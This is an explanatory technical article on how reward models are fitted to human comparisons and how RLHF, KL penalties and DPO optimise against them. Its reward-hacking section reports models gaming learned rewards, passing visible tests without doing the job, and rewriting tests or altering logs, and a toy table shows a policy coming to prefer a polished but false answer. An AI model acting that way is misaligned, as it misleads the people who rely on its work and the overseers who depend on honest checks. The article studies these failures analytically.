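# Reward models as maximum-likelihood estimates of human preference, and how reward hacking exploits their errors

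## Background: from human comparisons to a trained model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers fit it to a record of human choices between pairs of responses, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. Nobody has a scoring rule for a good summary or a tactful reply, so RLHF uses the reward model's estimates, which contain errors.

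Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training shifts that distribution towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

### Comparing instead of grading

People use rating scales differently, which is a problem when human judgements are collected as marks out of ten. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that the scale drifts between participants, and even within one participant from one day to the next, despite careful training. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality, some experts gave an average mark of 2.30 and others 3.65, and the share of marks at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A model fitted to such marks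 would partly learn the experts' marking habits. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for marks. The gain was modest, and personal habits still affected the comparisons. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did so on about a quarter of pairs.

The most direct test is an older study, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned each person to a scoring version or a comparing version. To measure errors the same way in both, they converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. When people estimated distances between cities in numbers, they ordered them wrongly 46% of the time, compared with 17% when they only had to say which distance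 was longer. The error rates for the areas of circles were 18% for scoring and 6% for comparing. The gap was smaller for counting spelling mistakes, at 46% against 40%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

Comparisons can provide information that scores lack, even though anyone holding scores can derive comparisons from them, because people do not compare items by first scoring each one privately and then ordering the scores. But a single comparison yields at most one bit, and Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons give the better final estimate only when their noise is low enough, which a small pilot can establish.

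In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. In simulated robotics, they found that a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to exact reward totals from the simulator, probably because the size of the totals varied so much. In Atari games, neither approach was consistently better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing is also easier than writing, since a person can often pick the better of two answers without being able to write an ideal one. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good.

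### The pipeline

The standard template comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate answers the contractors had written. The resulting model serves as the reference policy, the fixed starting point for measuring later drift.

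The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

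The reward model started as the fine-tuned language model, with its last layer, which produces word probabilities, replaced by one that outputs a single number. It had 6 billion parameters because training at GPT-3's full 175 billion could be unstable. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' scores into the predicted probability that a contractor prefers one to the other, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the fit, so the team shifted the scores to make the contractors' own demonstrations average zero.

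The last stage is policy optimisation. The policy receives one of about 31,000 further prompts and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable, in small steps. A penalty lowers the score as the policy drifts away from the reference policy. No human judges any response at this stage. The method worked well when measured by human preference, the standard it was designed to meet. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

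Developers can repeat the cycle by gathering comparisons of the newest policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some from optimised ones. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on text like the reference policy's, and then had to score the policy's outputs as optimisation changed them. Some later methods, most notably direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model.

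In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to recover a numerical scale from paired judgements of things such as weights, handwriting and attitudes. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that reward modelling still uses. Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method, including the drift penalty, to language models. In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts with 64,832 comparisons, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the posters had written. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method from one task to instructions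 of nearly any kind.

### Measuring rewards and drift

The true reward is the quality the designers want, which nobody observes directly. The proxy reward is the learned score that training maximises instead. Studying the gap between them requires a substitute for the true reward, and collecting new human judgements at every step is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. This model labels the comparisons used to fit a proxy, then scores the policy trained on that proxy. Its score is called the gold reward. The gold reward model is easy to query repeatedly, but it is still a model, and such experiments cannot detect flaws that both it and real annotators miss.

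Drift from the reference policy has a standard measure too, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence, one draws responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a useful example: if a policy discards everything outside some set of responses that had probability $p$, the divergence is $-\log p$. Keeping only a fixed 1% of what the reference policy would have written therefore gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The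 divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not whether it has improved.

The simplest way to optimise a proxy involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling one draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual formula for its divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a response's position when all responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed, and for the best of $n$ draws it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ there, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

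The calculation assumes that no response turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if the policy always gives the better one, its divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at $n = 64$ and keeps growing with $n$. For long texts, where any particular response is very improbable, the formula is close for moderate $n$. The divergence grows slowly, and OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats, as it had with reinforcement learning, would take an $n$ of around 60,000.

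Reinforcement learning trades reward against drift explicitly. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the second term. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one stock response, and it holds the policy near the kind of text the reward model has seen. This objective has an exact solution:

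$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On that reading a faulty reward model is faulty evidence, and a small $\beta$ amounts to trusting it heavily. PPO and its relatives only approximate the solution, but it shows where they are heading.

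Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: an adequate one (A), a good one (B), and a polished but false one (C). The reward model scores A and B accurately but C very inaccurately, and the reference policy almost never generates C.

| | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, adequate | 1 | 1 | 70% | 45% | 2% |
| B, good | 2 | 2 | 29% | 50% | 34% |
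| C, polished but false | 3 | 0 | 1% | 5% | 64% |
| Average proxy reward | | | 1.31 | 1.60 | 2.63 |
| Average true reward | | | 1.28 | 1.46 | 0.70 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.15 | 2.68 |

At β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e$, about 2.7. Most of B's added probability comes from A, and the true reward rises. At β = 0.25 the factor is $e^4$, about 55, which is enough to make C, once rare, the usual response. The proxy reward rises throughout. Best-of-n also favors C, because it picks C whenever C appears among the draws, which happens 4% of the time with four draws and 47% of the time with 64.

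### Learned rewards in 2026

Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers check answers automatically against a known solution or a set of tests. For open-ended work, many now use rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria. A language model grades the response on each criterion and combines the grades into one number (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Large developers mix these sources, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). The mathematics of the previous pages still applies. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same exponential solution for human-preference and checkable rewards, which differ only in where $r$ comes from.

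Learned reward models remain useful for tasks without checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one base model with several combinations of reward and prompts. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%, whichever reward the run used. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the model trained with a reward model on chat prompts scored 77.0, compared with 62.8 for the one trained with checkable rewards on mathematics, after correction for length and formatting. The two runs also used different prompts, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the reward model alone.

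Rubrics have the same proxy problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by changing the criteria during training and having the judge compare responses in pairs, as in Thurstone's method, but with a machine as the annotator. People preferred the resulting model's creative writing to the base model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

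### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not gain true reward. Formal definitions are stricter and usually require the true reward to fall. Christiano and colleagues reported an early case in the table-tennis game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned part of the goal from early, clumsy play, and the agent maximised that part.

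The term "reward hacking" also covers behaviour with other causes. A coding model may write a program that passes the visible tests without doing the job, because somebody wrote the tests by hand and left them incomplete. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites cases that the evaluation organisation METR found in leading models. A model with access to its own testing environment may go further and rewrite the tests or alter the logs, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes as exploitation of the environment. Such tampering would defeat even a perfect reward function. A learned reward can fail even when the grading machinery is intact and no test is incomplete, because the reward model can overestimate how good a response is. From here on, reward hacking means the exploitation of such errors.

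## The Bradley-Terry likelihood and what it identifies

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from a specific model of how people compare things, and that model already contains most of the assumptions that later fail.

### From noisy judgements to probabilities

Suppose each response to a prompt has a fixed utility, a number for how good it is, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the utilities of two responses. A person comparing them perceives each utility with some error, as $r_1+\varepsilon_1$ and $r_2+\varepsilon_2$, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. Economists call this a random utility model. To get a formula for the probability that the person picks the first response, we have to choose a distribution for the errors.

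The Bradley-Terry formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that hydrologists use for the highest flood of a year. A standard Gumbel error falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Take two independent errors of this kind. To find the chance that response 1 wins, suppose that it looks as good as $u$, multiply the density of that event by the chance that response 2 looks worse than $u$, and integrate over all values of $u$:

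$$P(1 \succ 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_1)}\, e^{-e^{-(u-r_1)}}\; e^{-e^{-(u-r_2)}}\, du.$$

The two double exponentials combine into $\exp\!\big(-e^{-u}(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})\big)$. Substituting $z = e^{-u}$ leaves an elementary integral:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = e^{r_1}\int_0^{\infty} e^{-z(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}\,dz = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a winning probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, about 2.7.

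With normally distributed errors, the same reasoning leads to Thurstone's model, in which the winning probability is $\Phi\big((r_1-r_2)/\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two errors. The two models are hard to tell apart in the middle of the probability range but differ at the extremes. If the difference between the two normal errors has a standard deviation of 1, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap $r_1-r_2$ of 0.84 under Thurstone's model and 1.39 under Bradley-Terry, a ratio of 1.6. For a 99.9% preference, the gaps are 3.1 and 6.9, a ratio of 2.2.

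*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the logistic version to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929, before Bradley and Terry, for rating players in a tournament. Tournament results vary because a strong player sometimes has a bad day, but the source of randomness is less obvious when people compare two pieces of text. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) gives an interpretation in which each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each response and would always make the same choice. The randomness comes from drawing the annotator from a population. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so if each person judges each pair only once, we cannot tell from the data whether people are inconsistent or simply disagree with each other.

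### The likelihood and its gradient

A record of comparisons is a list of prompts $x_i$, each with a preferred response $y_i^w$ and a rejected response $y_i^l$. Let $r_\theta$ be a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\Delta_i = r_\theta(x_i,y_i^w) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^l)$ be the margin by which it scores the preferred response higher. If the choices are independent given the scores, the probability of the whole record is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

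$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i).$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ that makes this sum largest. Machine-learning code usually minimises an equivalent quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ell$ divided by the number of comparisons.

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i,y_i^w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i,y_i^l)\big].$$

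The bracket is the direction that raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front is the probability that the current model gives to the choice the person did not make. A comparison therefore has a weight of 0.1 if the model already predicts the person's choice with 90% confidence, and 0.9 if it predicts the opposite choice with 90% confidence. The expression does not depend on how much better the preferred response was, so the size of a gap can be inferred only from how often people make the same choice in similar comparisons.

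### A worked fit

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and each pair is compared ten times. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 9 times, so A has 17 wins in total, B has 9 and C has 4. If each response has its own score, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that score is the response's observed wins minus its expected wins under the model.

Start with all scores at zero. Every comparison is then a coin toss, so the model expects 10 wins for each response, and the gradient is +7 for A, −1 for B and −6 for C. A step of one tenth of the gradient moves the scores to 0.7, −0.1 and −0.6. The expected wins become 14.8, 9.3 and 5.9, and the gradient shrinks to +2.2, −0.3 and −1.9. Repeating such steps leads to the point where expected and observed wins agree:

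$$10\,[\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A-r_C)] = 17, \qquad 10\,[\sigma(r_B-r_A)+\sigma(r_B-r_C)] = 9.$$

Only two of the three equations need solving, because the third follows from them. With C's score set to zero, the solution is about 2.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The log-likelihood rises from −20.8 at the start to −14.4. The table also shows Thurstone's model fitted to the same choices, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference between errors.

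| | Observed | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 80% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| B preferred to C | 70% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| A preferred to C | 90% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Score of A | | 2.22 | 1.32 |
| Score of B | | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Score of C | | 0 | 0 |

The fit is close because the three results are nearly consistent with a single scale. An 80% preference has log-odds of 1.39 and a 70% preference has log-odds of 0.85. Adding them gives 2.23 for A over C, close to the 2.20 from the direct comparison. Two free scores generally cannot reproduce three percentages, so the maximum-likelihood scores are a compromise.

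Suppose instead that A had beaten B 9 times, B had beaten C 8 times and A had beaten C only 8 times. The win totals would still be 17, 9 and 4. Because the equations above use only these totals, the fitted scores would be the same. The model would still predict win rates of 80%, 70% and 90% for the three pairs, but the observed rates would be 90%, 80% and 80%. A developer couldn't detect this mismatch from the scores alone and would have to compare the predictions with the choices pair by pair.

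### From a table of scores to a language model

Reward models cannot estimate a separate score for every response in this way. Sun and colleagues contrast them with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One such leaderboard had 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. Reward modelling compares individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. $N$ responses therefore give about $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes on the order of $N\log N$ even in theory. A table of separate scores would also be useless because the maximum-likelihood score of a response that has won its only comparison is infinite, and the table would have no entry for a new response.

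The remedy is to make the score a function of the text. A pretrained language model already converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, from which it would normally predict the next word. In a reward model the new last layer, or "scalar head", instead multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_\eta(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y).$$

Liu and colleagues report that $\phi$ has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The margin between two responses is then $\eta^\top[\phi(x,y^w)-\phi(x,y^l)]$. Putting this into the likelihood gives ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as the inputs. Statisticians have fitted Bradley-Terry scores to features in this way since 1973. Suppose there are two features, with fitted weights of 1 per correct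 fact and 0.5 per hundred words. If one response has one more correct fact and 200 fewer words than the other, its margin is $1-1=0$, and the model predicts an even split.

The regression has no intercept, so swapping the two responses turns a probability of $p$ into $1-p$. This is sensible for a measure of quality, but it means the model cannot represent a habit of picking whichever response comes first. Sports statisticians add a term for home advantage to handle a similar effect. Standard reward models have no such term, and if developers shuffle the order of presentation, the habit adds noise to the preference data.

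If $\phi$ is fixed, the log-likelihood is concave, so the fitting can't get stuck at a lower local peak. In practice developers train the whole network, including the features, and concavity is no longer guaranteed. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network still recovers the true differences in reward as the data grow, if the true reward is a smooth function of the features and the training comes close enough to the optimum. Their error bound divides by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is close to the probability of the preference. This product is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a 99% preference, so the same small error in a predicted probability corresponds to an error in reward about 25 times as large for the 99% preference. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses of similar quality.

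### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did. The Gumbel model extends to this case with no new assumption about the noise. Each response gets one noisy perceived utility, and the annotator sorts them. The result is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_j}+e^{r_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}}.$$

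One can read this as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on, with each response picked with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. With the fitted scores from the example, A comes first with probability 73%, and B then beats C with probability 70%, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 51%. The three rankings that put A ahead of B together have probability 80%, the same as the probability that A beats B in the pairwise model. With $K=2$, the formula is Bradley-Terry.

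A well-known weakness of the Plackett-Luce model is that the relative odds of choosing one response over another never depend on the other options. Economists illustrate the problem with a commuter who is indifferent between a car and a red bus. When an identical blue bus becomes available, the model gives each option a probability of one third, although the commuter would presumably still drive half the time. The same problem can arise with sampled responses, since a batch can easily contain two that are nearly the same.

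InstructGPT's team split each ranking into pairs instead of using this formula. Under Plackett-Luce, every pair taken by itself follows Bradley-Terry, so fitting the pairs still estimates the right scores. But a likelihood that treats the pairs as independent overstates the evidence. A ranking of nine responses is one of 362,880 possible orders and carries at most 18.5 bits of information, yet the likelihood counts it as 36 separate choices, one for each pair. Fang and colleagues call the result a quasi-maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that it maximises a likelihood known to be slightly wrong.

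### The assumptions

The derivation and the fit have used the following assumptions, and treating the fitted score as a measure of quality adds a few more.

1. Each response to a prompt has one fixed utility, whatever the other response in the comparison happens to be.
2. All annotators share these utilities and differ only in their errors.
3. The errors are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread for every response, prompt and annotator.
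4. The errors do not systematically favour any kind of response, so the utility behind people's choices is the true reward.
5. Given the scores, each choice is independent of the others.
6. The selection of pairs for comparison does not depend on the utilities of the responses.
7. Some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the utilities, and training finds it.
8. The comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine the scores of the responses that the optimised policy will write.

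Assumptions 1 to 3 produce the logistic formula. They also imply that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. This rules out circular preferences and can be checked in data. Assumptions 5 and 6 justify multiplying the probabilities. Assumptions 7 and 8 matter because developers apply the score function to text nobody has compared.

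It is often hard to tell which assumption has failed. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with each other 73% of the time. Under assumption 2, if all pairs were equally difficult, each contractor would have picked the better response with probability 84%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.65 points. The same 73% could also come from contractors who want different things and never make a mistake, or from a mixture of very easy pairs and pairs so hard that contractors can only guess.

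Assumption 4 lets us treat a description of choices as a measure of quality, and a good fit is not evidence for it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who attend only partly to the content and otherwise fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Choices influenced by such defaults can still fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. The model then predicts every choice correctly, but its scores mix what people would prefer on reflection with what they pick out of habit. The choices alone don't determine how to separate the two. The paper proves that, without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of reward, attention and default explains the same data.

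### What unlimited data leaves open

Suppose all eight assumptions hold and developers can collect unlimited comparisons. They then know the exact probability of every choice they ask about. A quantity is identifiable if these probabilities determine it, and the rewards themselves are not identifiable.

The first gap is that the likelihood leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to $r(x,y)$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and $c(x)$ cancels in the difference between their rewards. Fang and colleagues state the general rule using a graph with a line between any two items that somebody has compared. Fixing one score in a connected piece of the graph fixes all the others in that piece, so each piece has one free constant. Annotators normally compare only responses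 to the same prompt, so the responses to each prompt form a separate piece.

People's choices do not constrain the overall level of a neural network's scores on each prompt, which depends on how the network was initialised and how it generalises. A score of 5 on one prompt and −3 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. There is also no score above which an answer is good enough, a limitation that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to overcome by adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the comparisons. InstructGPT's team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, but this fixed a single constant for the whole model and left the differences between prompts unchanged. Comparing answers to different prompts would put the scores for those prompts on a common scale. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical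 reason to avoid such comparisons, although they require trusting annotators to judge, for example, whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

The likelihood leaves an arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt, but this is mostly harmless for policy optimisation. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the reward enters as $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the constant multiplies the unnormalised probability of every response to a prompt by the same factor, and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels it. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that some attempts to correct a reward model do depend on these constants, even though the optimal policy does not. A training procedure that divides rewards by their spread across a batch of prompts has a similar weakness, because differences between the constants widen the spread and so shrink the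 reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

A feature's weight is also unidentifiable if the feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, because the weight then has no effect on the likelihood. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not help, since identifying the weight requires pairs in which the feature differs. Liu and colleagues state the general point that comparisons determine only those directions of $\eta$ that change a difference in reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that a reward model's scores are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

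The data also don't determine the unit of reward. The derivation used standard Gumbel errors. If the errors are $s$ times as large, the probability of a choice becomes $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/s)$, and doubling both the utilities and the errors leaves it unchanged. The data therefore determine only the ratio $r/s$. Standard practice sets $s=1$, which measures reward in units of annotators' noise, but other units would work as well. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a unit in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, and on that scale A's lead over C in the example would be 385 points. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fits weights on several rewards to pairwise choices and requires the weights to add up to one. This fixes the size of the weights, so it can estimate the noise.

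Because of this convention, a difference in reward measures how reliably people agree, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose that 95% of annotators prefer the version of an answer without spelling mistakes, but only 60% prefer the version with the right dose of a medicine, because most cannot tell which dose is right. The fitted reward gaps are 2.9 for the spelling and 0.4 for the dose. These choices are equally compatible with noisier judgments on medical questions, which would violate assumption 3, and with people caring seven times as much about spelling.

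### Why the unit matters for the policy

The policy that comes out of training depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their order. Multiply every reward by a positive number $c$, and the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right).$$

The factor outside the bracket does not affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

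The three-response example shows how large the effect can be. We assume the reference policy generates A, B and C equally often, and compare the optimal policies at $\beta=1$ under the two fits from the earlier table and under doubled Bradley-Terry scores.

| Reward model | Scores (A, B, C) | Optimal policy at β = 1 (A, B, C) | Best of 4 returns A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | 1.32, 0.50, 0 | 58%, 26%, 16% | 80% |
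| Bradley-Terry | 2.22, 0.84, 0 | 73%, 19%, 8% | 80% |
| Bradley-Terry, doubled | 4.43, 1.68, 0 | 93%, 6%, 1% | 80% |

The first two reward models are fitted to the same thirty choices, and their predictions for each pair differ by less than one percentage point. But their policies differ by 15 percentage points in how often they write A, only because one model assumes normal noise and the other Gumbel noise. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.6 for the Thurstone scores would make the two policies match.

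The last column bears on an argument by Sun and colleagues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. If so, any increasing transformation of the true reward would do, and the Bradley-Terry likelihood would be one option among several. They propose an ordinary classifier that predicts, for each response separately, whether it won its comparison. The right order is enough for best-of-n sampling, because an increasing transformation doesn't change which response scores highest. It is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which weighs gaps in reward against drift from the reference policy. Adjusting $\beta$ can undo a change of unit in the reward, but not a transformation that stretches some gaps and compresses others.

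The unit of reward in Bradley-Terry is a convention, but it gives $\beta$ a concrete meaning. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 80% of choices favour A over B, the odds of A rise by a factor of 4. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $4^{10}$, about a million. The policy is then nearly certain to favour A, even though 20% of choices favoured B and even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

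The same $\beta$ can mean different amounts of optimisation in different projects. Careful annotators choose more consistently than hurried ones, so the same difference in quality produces a larger gap in fitted reward. If the noise doubles, a pair that used to split 90 to 10 splits 75 to 25, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. An overfitted reward model exaggerates the gaps, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. How far two policies have moved is better compared by each one's KL divergence from the reference policy, which does not depend on the unit of reward.

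### Direct preference optimisation as the same estimator

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the one-stage alternative, maximises the same likelihood with the reward written in a different form. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward, here divided by $\beta$:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

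Any policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, namely $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each response than the reference policy does. The term with $Z(x)$ would be impossible to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the likelihood is blind to constants of that kind. Inserting the expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood leaves

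$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right),$$

which a developer can maximise by adjusting the policy directly, with no sampling and no reinforcement learning. The gradient has the same form as before. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it out: each step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the policy comes to predict the choice.

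In the example with three responses, the two methods give the same result. Maximising this likelihood on the thirty choices, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, yields a policy that produces A 73% of the time, B 19% and C 8%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 changes these to 93%, 6% and 1%, as doubling the rewards would.

DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model can produce different policies when the networks cannot represent every possible reward or policy, and on responses that nobody has compared. If the reference policy writes a fourth response, D, as often as the others, but D never appears in a comparison, the DPO likelihood is equally high whether D has a probability of 1% or 90%, because it depends only on the ratios among A, B and C. Training can even lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, as long as the rejected one falls proportionally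 more, and the lost probability then goes to responses outside the data. The comparisons don't directly determine a separate reward model's score for D either, so the model extrapolates from the scores of similar text. But reinforcement learning draws new responses and scores them with the reward model, whereas DPO, as Zhao notes, trains only on the responses in the comparisons unless developers collect more. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how over-optimisation would appear under the method, and whether a slight decline in one of its own experiments was an example.

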